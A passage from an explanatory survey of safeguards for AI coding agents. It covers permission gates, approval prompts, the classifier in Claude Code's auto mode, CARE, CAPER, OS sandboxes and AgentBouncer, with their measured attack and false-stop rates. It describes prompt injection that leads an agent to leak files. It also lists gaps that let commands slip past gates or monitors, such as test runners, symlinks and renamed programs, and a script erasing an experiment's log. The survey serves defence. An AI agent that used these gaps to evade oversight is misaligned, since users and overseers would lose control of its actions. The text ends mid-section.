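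Neither theorem protects secrets, because Li left the reading of files outside the project out of scope. A plan that printed a private key from elsewhere on the computer would satisfy both theorems, and the model would then read the key and might pass it on. A team that wants to keep such files private needs other controls on reading.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 harmful commands in the six test sets. Li had designed the system with these kinds of attack in mind, so tests on new material were more informative. ShellPlan also allowed none of the 207 harmful commands that several language models generated in attempts to defeat it.

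Li then gave ten language models 19 tasks under several forms of protection. Nine tasks contained an attack and ten were harmless. Without a gate, 62 of the 90 attack runs succeeded. A gate taken from an existing product reduced this only to 56, and a language model acting as judge reduced it to 6. With ShellPlan, no attack succeeded, though Li's confidence interval includes a true success rate of up to about 4%. The checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task.

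ShellPlan also prevented some ordinary work. The models completed 74 of 100 harmless runs with it, compared with 93 without a gate. No person was available to approve commands, so when ShellPlan stopped one, the agent had to find another way to do the task. Four of the ten harmless tasks were deliberately written to request shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and these tasks accounted for 15 of the 19 lost runs.

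The gate reduced task completion much less for stronger models. On the six standard development tasks, the six frontier models completed all 36 runs, the same as without a gate. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 harmless runs, down from 33. After a refusal, a strong model can usually rewrite the command more simply, while a weaker one often gives up or repeats the mistake. As models improve, a gate that accepts only part of the shell's syntax therefore stops them from completing fewer harmless tasks.

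Tasks written for an experiment may not resemble real work, so Li also tested ShellPlan on records of commands that agents had run while fixing bugs in public software projects. Li set the test plan beforehand. One set of records came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports used to test coding agents, and the other came from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps (75%) in the SWE-bench set and none of 108 in the OpenHands set.

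ShellPlan failed on the entire second set because every command in it began by changing to the project's folder with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. `cd` changes the shell's working directory instead of starting a program, and ShellPlan doesn't track that directory, so it stopped the whole line. Across both sets, 198 of the 221 needless stops came from `cd` and `nl`, a line-numbering program that had no list of permitted forms. Li considers both problems fixable. Claude Code already allows a change to a folder inside the project when the rest of the line is read-only, which suggests that a gate can track at least the simple cases.

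Other designs also have trouble with state that carries over from one command to the next. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studied a gate that judges structured actions instead of shell text. This avoids parsing the shell's syntax, but the gate can't use a variable set in one action to interpret the next. It also can't determine which program a bare name refers to, because the operating system resolves the name. Jing adds that an action without a stated target isn't necessarily harmless. ShellPlan instead accepts the shell commands that agents already write, so a team doesn't have to teach the model a new format.

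Replacing the shell also risks changing the result of a permitted command. Li compared ShellPlan with Bash on 343 distinct commands from the SWE-bench records (the match with the earlier 343 is a coincidence) and found identical results. A larger collection of human-written commands exposed one error, in which a nested command did not receive the input that Bash would have supplied. The command did no damage, but its incorrect output could lead an agent to a false conclusion.

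### Programs that run the project's code

ShellPlan's strongest results are for read-only work with a small group of utilities. In a mode that let the agent change project files, ShellPlan allowed only 2 of 20 ordinary changes, or 4 under a looser policy. An agent could still edit code in the many harnesses that provide a separate file-editing tool, but many routine shell commands would need approval.

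The effect-containment theorem doesn't cover interpreters, test runners or build tools. When a team supplies its own policy, ShellPlan sends all interpreters, and all programs whose main job is to start other programs, for approval. A team can allow a test runner or a build tool, which ShellPlan will then start without a shell, but ShellPlan can't predict what the tool will do. To measure the effect of allowing such a tool, Li added `pytest`, which runs Python tests, to the allowlist for the SWE-bench records. Of the 398 commands that ShellPlan then allowed, 44 had effects that the policy prohibited, and all 44 were runs of `pytest`. None of the 348 commands that used only specified utilities had prohibited effects.

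A more detailed rule for `pytest` wouldn't solve this, because the command's arguments select which tests to run. The tests determine which files change and which programs start, and the agent may have just edited them.

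## Approval by a person or a model

A rule for `pytest` fails because the command text doesn't contain the code that will run. Other commands describe their whole effect, and the text still doesn't settle whether they should run. Suppose an agent proposes this line:

`scp report.pdf ana@files.example.org:reports/`

`scp` copies a file to another computer. If the user asked the agent to send Ana a report, using `scp` to send it completes the task. If the user asked only for a summary, and a note planted in the report told the agent to send the report to Ana, the same command leaks a private document. A rule about options or operands can't distinguish the two cases, because the commands are identical. The approver has to know what the user asked for and what the user had the authority to allow.

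The approver may also lack facts about the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command meant to remove old build files and then rebuild the program. In one project it deletes only the build folder, but in another, with different build instructions, it deletes the source code and its version history.

### What a person sees

When a command needs human approval, the harness pauses and shows the user a request. Most products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. Products usually keep more informative displays, such as a preview of the changed lines, for file edits.

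Users can't judge a command's effects if the approval prompt doesn't show them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, the user had let the harness approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One prompt asked for approval to run a project's Python setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented harm.

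### What the 93% figure shows

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. People usually cite a figure from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The post doesn't report how many of those requests were harmful, so the figure can't measure how carefully people review them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user ought to refuse 70. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 70 and approve the rest, for an approval rate of 93%. A reviewer who refused 70 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would let through about 65 of the 70 bad ones.

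A later figure has the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an approval rate of 97% and said that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users evidently do refuse some requests, but they reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a routine command.

The same article describes a more direct test of permission review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

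Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most testers approved the dangerous command even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main reason they approved it, though the decline is consistent with fatigue. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than the approval rate because every tester faced a command that should have been refused.

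The cost formula for name lists treated asking the user for approval like refusing the command. But if users catch only 13.6% of harmful commands, asking is much closer to allowing the command, except that it also interrupts the user.

Many users reduce or turn off permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Fewer prompts could make people more attentive, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in a simulation that they help only if the remaining prompts concern the actions that matter. The simulation assumed that each prompt makes the next approval more likely, and the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed size of this effect.

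### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It then approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder. It sends everything else to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, apart from a few cases it handles separately, such as deleting critical folders. Shell commands that request access to particular network hosts go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches, because the rule approves the command but not its destination.

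The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the text of each command. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the output of earlier commands and the contents of files and web pages, where planted instructions usually enter. But this means the classifier can't always check where a detail came from. Anthropic notes that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

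The classifier then makes its decision in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages before the launch:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Needless stops | 8.5% | 0.4% |
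| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | False allows | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | False allows | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces needless stops but increases false allows. The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

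In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted something that looked like the user's approval without checking whether it covered the damage the action could do. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server.

The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent, under which a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. A specific approval normally covers only one action. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, but the classifier may lose that instruction if the harness drops the message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

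When Claude Code blocks an action, the session continues and the agent receives the reason, so it can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval.

### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic has since given the classifier information that the command text lacks. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether any exist and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a `git push` is public or private, because the same push can be routine or a leak.

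Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic had never received, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples the company had studied.

A test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, is harder to interpret because Claude models resisted almost every prompt injection attempt even with the checks off, which left little for the classifier to stop. An average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded without the checks, and none of 720 succeeded in auto mode.

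Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and perhaps used manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference.

An independent test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target, the possible damage or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

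Part of the problem was that 36.8% of all actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. An agent can sometimes edit a file to get the same result as running a command. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and stopped 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The 17% and the 81.0% are compatible because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which are less common in ordinary work. Their test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic's later changes. The model judge in Li's ShellPlan trial let far fewer attacks through, but the attacks in that trial were more clearly harmful. A model approver's error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

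### Following an authorisation that is written down

If unclear permission is the problem, a model should do better when the permission is explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 50 scenarios. Each scenario keeps one operation fixed, such as a refund of a certain amount to a certain customer, and changes only the evidence of authority. The operation is authorised in two versions, for example by an active delegation, and forbidden in two others, for example because the delegation has been withdrawn. An approver that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half the cases wrong.

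The researchers used 160 of these cases to compare eight guardrails, which are models or programs that review an agent's actions. Two got every case right. Three others allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 authorised ones. One guardrail, designed to detect unsafe content, allowed all the authorised operations but also 72 of the forbidden ones. A refund is not unsafe content, regardless of who approves it, so this guardrail had no way to apply the policy.

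A guardrail can also appear strict because it is broken. In one run, Jing and colleagues asked a small model for a detailed structured review. The guardrail blocked every forbidden operation but allowed only 10 of the 80 authorised ones. The model had often produced output that the software couldn't read, which the software treated as a refusal. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the guardrail still blocked every forbidden operation and allowed 71 of the authorised ones. Both versions would have scored the same on a test that counted only blocked attacks.

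Adding a second approver can introduce more errors than it removes. On 1,215 requests from formal access policies, the best model wrongly allowed one. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error, but the second model refused 171 authorised requests that the first had correctly approved.

These cases are easier to judge than a coding agent's in one respect, because the policy and the evidence are written out in full. Even so, three security experts working independently agreed on 186 of the 200 original cases, so trained people sometimes read a written authorisation differently. *SudoBench* (2026), another set of paired scenarios, avoids this difficulty by rewriting or discarding any pair whose correct verdict was open to argument. A model may do well on such tests and still struggle with a vague request such as "clean up old branches".

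Coding agents could narrow the gap by recording what the user has authorised. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the approval models of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and reports in its title that an explicit scope improves their decisions.

### How CARE combines scores with a model

A model's judgement takes time and can vary, so a gate might use fixed rules for clear cases and a model for the rest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built such a gate for shell commands. It first normalises the command by removing wrappers and undoing simple disguises, without running anything. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

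- **Structure.** CARE parses the command and looks for risky constructions, such as sending text straight to an interpreter.
- **Meaning.** It assigns the program to a class, from read-only to destructive, and raises the score for risky options or targets.
- **Paths.** It checks which files the command names. Writing to a system folder scores higher than reading from one, while private keys and passwords score high either way.
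- **Known patterns.** It compares the command with 139 rules, most of them based on MITRE ATT&CK or GTFOBins.

CARE multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It allows the command if the total is below the lower threshold and refuses it if the total is at or above the upper threshold. If the total falls between the two, CARE refuses the command when one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, and otherwise sends it to a language model.

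Here is the calculation for the `scp` command above, with invented scores, weights and thresholds:

| Evidence | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure: one plain command | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Meaning: sends data over the network | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Paths: an ordinary project file | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Known patterns: copies to another computer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | | | **0.32** |

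With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60, the command falls into the middle band and goes to the model. If the file were a private key, the path score would rise to 1 and add 0.30, bringing the total to 0.62. CARE would then refuse the command without sending it to the model.

The model receives the command, the total and the checks that raised it, but not the user's request or the conversation. It can judge whether such a transfer is routine, but not whether the user wanted Ana to have this report. CARE therefore doesn't establish whether the user authorized a command, even when it sends that command to a model.

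### What the model added to CARE

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, which they had kept apart from the data they used for tuning.

| Gate | F1 | Dangerous commands caught | Needless stops | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best other set of fixed rules | 72.62% | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Model judging every command | 73.09% | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
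| CARE without its model | 84.99% | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with its model | 85.64% | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

Most of CARE's advantage came from the fixed scores. The model raised F1 by 0.65 percentage points, and the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.25). The model also made the average check take almost seven times as long, though 2.32 milliseconds is still too short for a user to notice.

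The model reviewed only 23 of the 549 commands. The middle band contained 117, but CARE refused 94 of those on strong evidence. The model changed the verdict on 3 of the 23, all harmless file transfers between computers, which cut the needless stops from 6 to 3.

The model also couldn't catch any additional dangerous commands. Without the model, CARE refuses everything in the middle band, so the model can only turn refusals into approvals, like the second stage of auto mode. The 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed scored below the lower threshold and never reached the model. A slightly lower threshold would have caught 96.82% of the dangerous commands, but the version without the model would then have stopped 23.10% of the safe ones.

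On another test, the model made CARE less safe. The researchers had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a container. Without a gate, 74.83% of them succeeded. CARE's fixed scores reduced this to 37.33%, but adding the model raised it to 52.50%, because the model approved attacks that the scores had flagged. The researchers suggest this happened because the same language model wrote and judged the attacks.

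A model was more useful for unfamiliar programs. The researchers tested CARE and a model that judged every command on 69 safe commands and 69 GTFOBins entries for programs they hadn't used when writing CARE's rules. CARE scored an F1 of 68.91%, and the model scored 83.56%. But the model also stopped 23.19% of the safe commands, while CARE stopped 13.04%. Fixed scores depend on somebody having described the program, a weakness Chen and Lin also found in denylists.

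The base-rate problem also applies to CARE. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1 command in 100 were dangerous, CARE would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands in every 10,000 but also stop about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes.

### Judging what a command did

An approver could decide more accurately if it had information about the command's effects as well as the user's request. Wu and colleagues built CAPER, which runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access and holds back the output. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves the command, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores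 the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a project's tool, and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a matching version with the same request and command but a safe tool.

| What the approver receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
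| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects to go on, the approver prevented much of the harm only by also stopping most of the harmless counterparts. Having the model predict the effects reduced the harm further but didn't reduce the needless stops, because the approver was still unsure what the tool would do.

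CARE and auto mode stopped few commands in either group, and 69.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under CARE and 62.7% under auto mode. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so the 62.7% figure is better evidence of auto mode's design than of its performance in Anthropic's product. In both systems, the approver usually had no information about the tool's contents.

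Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as for a model that received no report. The work needed to make a trial run safe is a bigger drawback. Restoring the container can't recall data that has already left it, so CAPER has to block network access, which some ordinary commands need. A tool might also do nothing harmful during the trial and cause damage later, or an attacker might spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless. The tests didn't include attackers who adapted to CAPER in these ways. CAPER also runs every harmful command before a person or model has judged it, so its safety depends on the container holding the command's effects.

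## Limits on what a command can touch

CAPER confines a command for a trial run so that a model can inspect the result. A harness can also keep a command confined during its real run. The rule then lists files, network destinations and processes instead of programs, and the operating system enforces it on any program that tries to access them.

Codex users can restrict access to the files themselves with a permission profile, a set of rules about what commands may read, write and connect to. In an example from OpenAI, one line of the profile denies access to every file in the project whose name ends in `.env`. That line applies to `cat`, to a file comparison program and to a Python script the agent has just written. This avoids the gaps that Chen and Lin found in denylists, which could keep `cat` from printing a `.env` file but miss other programs.

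A gate has to work out a command's effects from its text and check that none are harmful. A sandbox restricts every command to a permitted set of effects, whatever the command would otherwise do, so a team can examine that set once instead of examining every command. Anthropic says that the limits of Claude Code's sandbox hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

The sandbox permits every action within its limits, including harmful ones. If commands may write to the project folder, `find` can delete the source code there as well as old build files.

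### A Linux sandbox, step by step

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, an open-source program that starts another program with a restricted view of the computer. Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of a shared system resource, such as the network connections or the list of running processes.

Suppose an agent runs `pytest` in a project, and the user lets commands write only to the project folder. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex prepares the sandbox roughly like this:

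1. Bubblewrap shows the command the computer's whole file system, but in read-only form.
2. It places a writable view of the project folder on top.
3. Inside the project, it makes a few sensitive folders read-only again, including Git's data and Codex's own settings. If one of them doesn't exist yet, it blocks the location so that the command can't create it.
4. It puts the command in separate user and process namespaces, so the command can't see or stop programs that run outside the sandbox.
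5. It gives the command a network namespace with no outside connection. If the user permits some websites, Codex adds a bridge that leads only to its proxy, a program that makes connections on the command's behalf.
6. Codex sets a flag that keeps the command from gaining extra privileges, and installs a seccomp filter, which the kernel consults at every system call. The filter blocks calls that could open a connection around the proxy.
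7. Codex starts `pytest`, and every process that `pytest` starts inherits the same limits.

If one of the tests now tries to delete a file in the user's home folder, the kernel blocks the deletion and the test gets an error, even though the deletion never appeared in the command. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Git and package managers also inherit these limits.

Codex needs several mechanisms because each can enforce only some of the limits. A seccomp filter receives the system call's number and raw arguments, but it can't look up the file name that an argument points to. It can therefore block whole types of network call, but it can't allow writing to one file and forbid writing to another. Codex must limit file access with either bubblewrap, which gives the command an altered view of the file system, or Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files before it starts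 a command.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how Codex on Linux restricted file access with Landlock and network access with seccomp. OpenAI has since made bubblewrap the default and kept Landlock as a fallback for simple policies. Bubblewrap can handle nested exceptions, such as a writable project that contains a forbidden folder with one writable folder inside it. The narrowest rule that covers a file applies to it.

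### Letting some connections through

Blocking all of a command's network access is simpler than limiting it to certain websites. At the system-call level, a connection goes to an IP address, and one address can serve many sites. Claude Code and Codex therefore filter websites through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.

In Claude Code, environment variables configure programs to send their traffic to the proxy. The proxy compares the requested host name with the user's lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the user or the reviewing model usually decides. The proxy also blocks a host name that resolves only to a local address, which might belong to a private service on the user's computer.

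The network namespace provides the protection, and the environment variables only direct traffic. A program that ignores the variables has no other route out, so it fails to connect. Plain `scp`, which the agent used to send Ana a report, ignores them, so in Claude Code's sandbox it can't reach her server even if the user has allowed the host.

Checking connections also avoids the problem that made argument patterns for `curl` fragile, because the proxy receives the host name that `curl` actually requests. If the website redirects `curl` to another site, `curl` must request that host through the proxy too.

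A command may need a destination that isn't on the list. In auto mode, the agent submits the command along with the hosts it requires, and the reviewing model assesses them together. Approval opens those hosts for that command only. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### macOS, Windows and the defaults

On macOS, both harnesses use Seatbelt, Apple's sandbox framework. The harness supplies a policy for which files and connections the command may use, and macOS enforces it on the command and its child processes. By default, Claude Code's policy blocks every connection except the one to its proxy. On Windows, Codex can run commands under special accounts with fewer rights and add firewall rules. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so Anthropic tells users who want one to run Claude Code inside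 Windows Subsystem for Linux.

The two products also start from different defaults, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Writing | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Reading | Nearly the whole computer | The whole file system, unless a profile narrows it |
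| Network | No hosts until someone approves them | Off |
| If the sandbox can't work | Runs commands without it, unless a setting forbids this | Refuses a command whose limits it can't enforce |

A command that can write only to the project can still read private keys elsewhere on the disk, unless the user denies access to them. Anthropic warns about this and says that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

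Both products keep some files inside the writable area read-only. Claude Code protects its own settings, the shell's startup files and the scripts that Git runs automatically. A command that edited the settings could give itself more access the next time, and one that edited a startup file could plant code that runs later, outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands only. Its file-editing tool follows separate permission rules, and external tools and the user's own automation scripts run with the user's full access. A user who wants to confine these too has to run the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine.

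Exceptions to the sandbox can bring back name-based rules. Claude Code lets users list commands that run outside the sandbox, for tools that can't work inside it. The harness matches these entries against the command text, so a broad entry covers everything the named program can do. Anthropic warns that if an entry covers an interpreter or a script in the working folder, the agent can write code and then run it without the sandbox's limits. If a tool needs only one more folder or host, Anthropic recommends allowing it in the sandbox instead of exempting the tool.

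### What a sandbox did with ParseGap's test cases

Li tested one agent's sandbox separately from its permission gate, using cases from the same sets that had got past the gates. One version of the sandbox was read-only, and the other, workspace-write, let commands change files in the project.

| Test set | Read-only | Workspace-write |
|---|---|---|
| 55 uses of documented utility features | No lasting file changes | 4 changed files in the project |
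| 33 cases from published advisories | No lasting file changes | 2 made lasting changes |
| 20 changes to ordinary project files | No lasting file changes | Permitted all 20 |
| 8 changes to Git's own data | No lasting file changes | Blocked all 8 |
| 968 attack templates | Not tested | No changes outside the project |

Every product gate allowed some of the 55 utility cases. The read-only sandbox had no information about these utilities, but it prevented every lasting change because each one required a file write, which the kernel blocked.

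The zeros cover only lasting changes to files. In 18 of the 55 cases, the utility was supposed to start another program, which a read-only sandbox doesn't prevent. The sandbox only limits what the new program can change. Li also monitored only the project folder and two locations outside it, and didn't test whether a command could read secrets.

The workspace-write sandbox permitted all 20 ordinary changes, as its user had asked. The test set included deletions as well as edits, and write access to a folder covers both. An agent needs this access to edit a project, so a read-only sandbox can't be the usual setting for that work.

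In one agent that Li tested, approving a command also turned off its sandbox. A gate and a sandbox protect the user much better if they work independently, because a harmful command then has to get past both. Suppose a gate wrongly allows 30 of 100 harmful commands, and a sandbox would contain 90 of the 100. If their failures are unrelated, about 3 commands do damage. If approval turns the sandbox off, all 30 do. In practice the failures may overlap, but an independent sandbox can only reduce the damage from commands the gate allows.

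Li therefore makes it a design requirement that permission to run a command never loosens the sandbox. Some commands need more access, but granting it is a separate decision about a particular file or destination. That decision can be narrow. For example, Claude Code's approval of hosts for a single command gives that command the connection it needs without changing the limits on files.

### Judging an action by its target

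A sandbox enforces broad limits, but it can't distinguish an edit from a deletion in the same folder. The gate in Qishuai Jing's *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* checks the action as well as the target. It evaluates a typed action, which specifies the verb (such as delete or copy), the files it applies to, and information that identifies the program.

A separate component produces this description from a command. It follows each file name to the object it refers to and assigns that object to a zone, such as the working area, a protected area or an area reserved for administrators. Suppose a command copies a draft over `out/report.txt`, which looks like an ordinary project file but is a symbolic link to a file outside the project. The gate treats the command as a write to the outside file. If the component can't work out the action, for example because the command uses a pipeline,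 the gate doesn't allow the command by default.

When a person approves an action, the gate issues a single-use credential tied to the verb, the exact files, the arguments and the content. If any of these change between approval and execution, the credential no longer matches and the action fails.

To test whether the gate prevented real effects, Jing ran 65 small scripts on Linux and compared the files before and after. The policy forbade 57 and permitted 8. Jing also wrote the same policy as a profile for AppArmor, a Linux security feature that restricts a program to listed files and abilities.

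| Protection | Forbidden scripts that took effect | Permitted scripts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | – |
| Gate, blocking only what it denies | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, also blocking what it would ask about | 0 | 8 |
| AppArmor profile | 8 | 0 |

AppArmor did not block 8 of the 25 effects, for two reasons. A profile that grants write access to a folder can't stop a command from destroying the folder's contents, and a workspace-write sandbox has the same weakness. AppArmor's rules also apply to paths, so they can miss a protected file that somebody has made available under another path, which the gate can detect.

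The gate's 8 needless stops in the third row all came from comment lines and other standard text that Jing's script generator had added, not from any real action. With this text removed, the stricter setting blocked no permitted scripts.

Jing gave the gate the text of each script, which helped it in the comparison with AppArmor. Without the text, the gate would have seen only the command to run the script and could have judged only the script's location. AppArmor doesn't need the text because it acts on the running program. An agent could also run a compiled program, whose actions nobody can read as a list of shell commands.

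Jing wrote the gate, the policy and the test cases, so all three may share the same blind spots. To look for these, Jing introduced 50 deliberate faults into the gate and ran the tests, which detected 46. Three of the four undetected faults revealed cases that the tests didn't cover, such as a declared path that passes through a symbolic link.

Two of the forbidden scripts targeted the experiment's log. One of them erased the 47 results recorded so far in the run without the gate, and the software continued with a new log. A harness should therefore keep its records where the agent's commands can't write.

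### Why rules transferred by capability

Jing first built the system for Windows, with 313 test cases, then moved it to Linux. In an early review, 25 of the Windows cases seemed to have no Linux counterpart. But when Jing compared what the commands did instead of their names, only 4 remained without one. Three read or changed the Windows registry, and the fourth used Wmic, the Windows management tool.

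| What the command does | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a process | `taskkill` | `pkill` |
| Schedules a program to run later | `schtasks` | `crontab` |
| Lists disks | `Get-Disk` | `lsblk` |

A rule that forbids the Windows command `taskkill` has no effect on Linux, which has no such program. A rule against stopping other people's processes has the same purpose on both systems, though somebody has to connect it to the right commands. Jing reviewed 82 that were hard to translate, including the 25 cases. Of these, 43 could be rewritten for Linux, and 21 involved the same capability through a different mechanism or were already covered. Another 16 didn't apply to the Linux setup, and 2 stayed unresolved.

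A rule translated word for word from Windows to Linux may not protect the same folder. Windows ignores case in the names of environment variables, so a rule can protect the folder a variable refers to however its name is capitalized. On Linux, the same name in lowercase is a different variable, which may be empty or refer to another folder.

Translation also lost some protection. Ten cases had relied on rules that protect a folder by name, such as the folder where a version-control program keeps its data. Jing's gate applies rules by zone and had no equivalent, so it treated these folders like the rest of the working area. A team that replaces names with zones has to give such folders their own zone, as Codex and Claude Code do when they make parts of a project read-only.

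### A program's name is not its identity

The same command name can start different program files on two computers, or on one computer after somebody changes PATH. One program can also run under several names if somebody copies it under other names.

If the command gives the program's location, Jing's gate hashes the file and can recognise a renamed copy by its contents. To decide whether to allow the command, the gate would also need a list of known program files and what each is allowed to do. Jing leaves that list to whoever runs the system, and someone has to keep it current because every update changes a program's hash.

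Even a perfect list would only establish which program is about to run. This helps against an attacker who plants a fake `git` in the project folder, but not against harmful use of the real one. A name-based rule doesn't reliably establish which program will run or what it will do.

### Deciding at each system call

A sandbox's limits usually stay the same during a task, but coding tasks need very different access. Adding a line to the shell's startup file is necessary if the user asks the agent to change PATH, but suspicious if the user asks for a better README. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to make such decisions while the command runs. The system intercepts system calls and decides on each one before the kernel carries it out.

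In one test attack, the agent has a tool that is described as checking whether a code change is well formed. The tool does this but also silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. A gate that reads the tool call detects nothing wrong, and the tool's output shows only the expected result. AgentBouncer blocks the request to delete the file and lets the rest of the tool's work continue.

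AgentBouncer uses seccomp in a different way from Codex. Instead of blocking a type of call outright, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the agent's environment. AgentBouncer reduces it to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then goes through up to four steps:

1. If the model has already decided on the same request during this task, AgentBouncer reuses the decision.
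2. Otherwise, it checks a fixed profile of 60 permissions for things that nearly every program needs, such as shared code libraries.
3. If the profile doesn't cover the request, it checks whether the model has already approved everything in a folder that contains the file.
4. If not, it asks the model.

The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's explanation for it and the request. It judges how necessary and how safe the request is. It rejects any unsafe request, however necessary it seems, and approves a safe request that the task clearly needs. The less obvious the need, the more certain the model must be that the request is safe.

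A program gets an ordinary permission error when its request fails, and many programs can continue running. For example, when `ls` shows who owns each file, it looks up the owners' names in a system file. If AgentBouncer refuses access to that file, `ls` prints their numeric user IDs instead.

Network traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the model can check the full address and the data. In one attack, a program tried to read a system configuration file and send it to an unrelated server. The model usually allowed the read, which was harmless by itself, but blocked every attempt to send the file.

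### What AgentBouncer stopped

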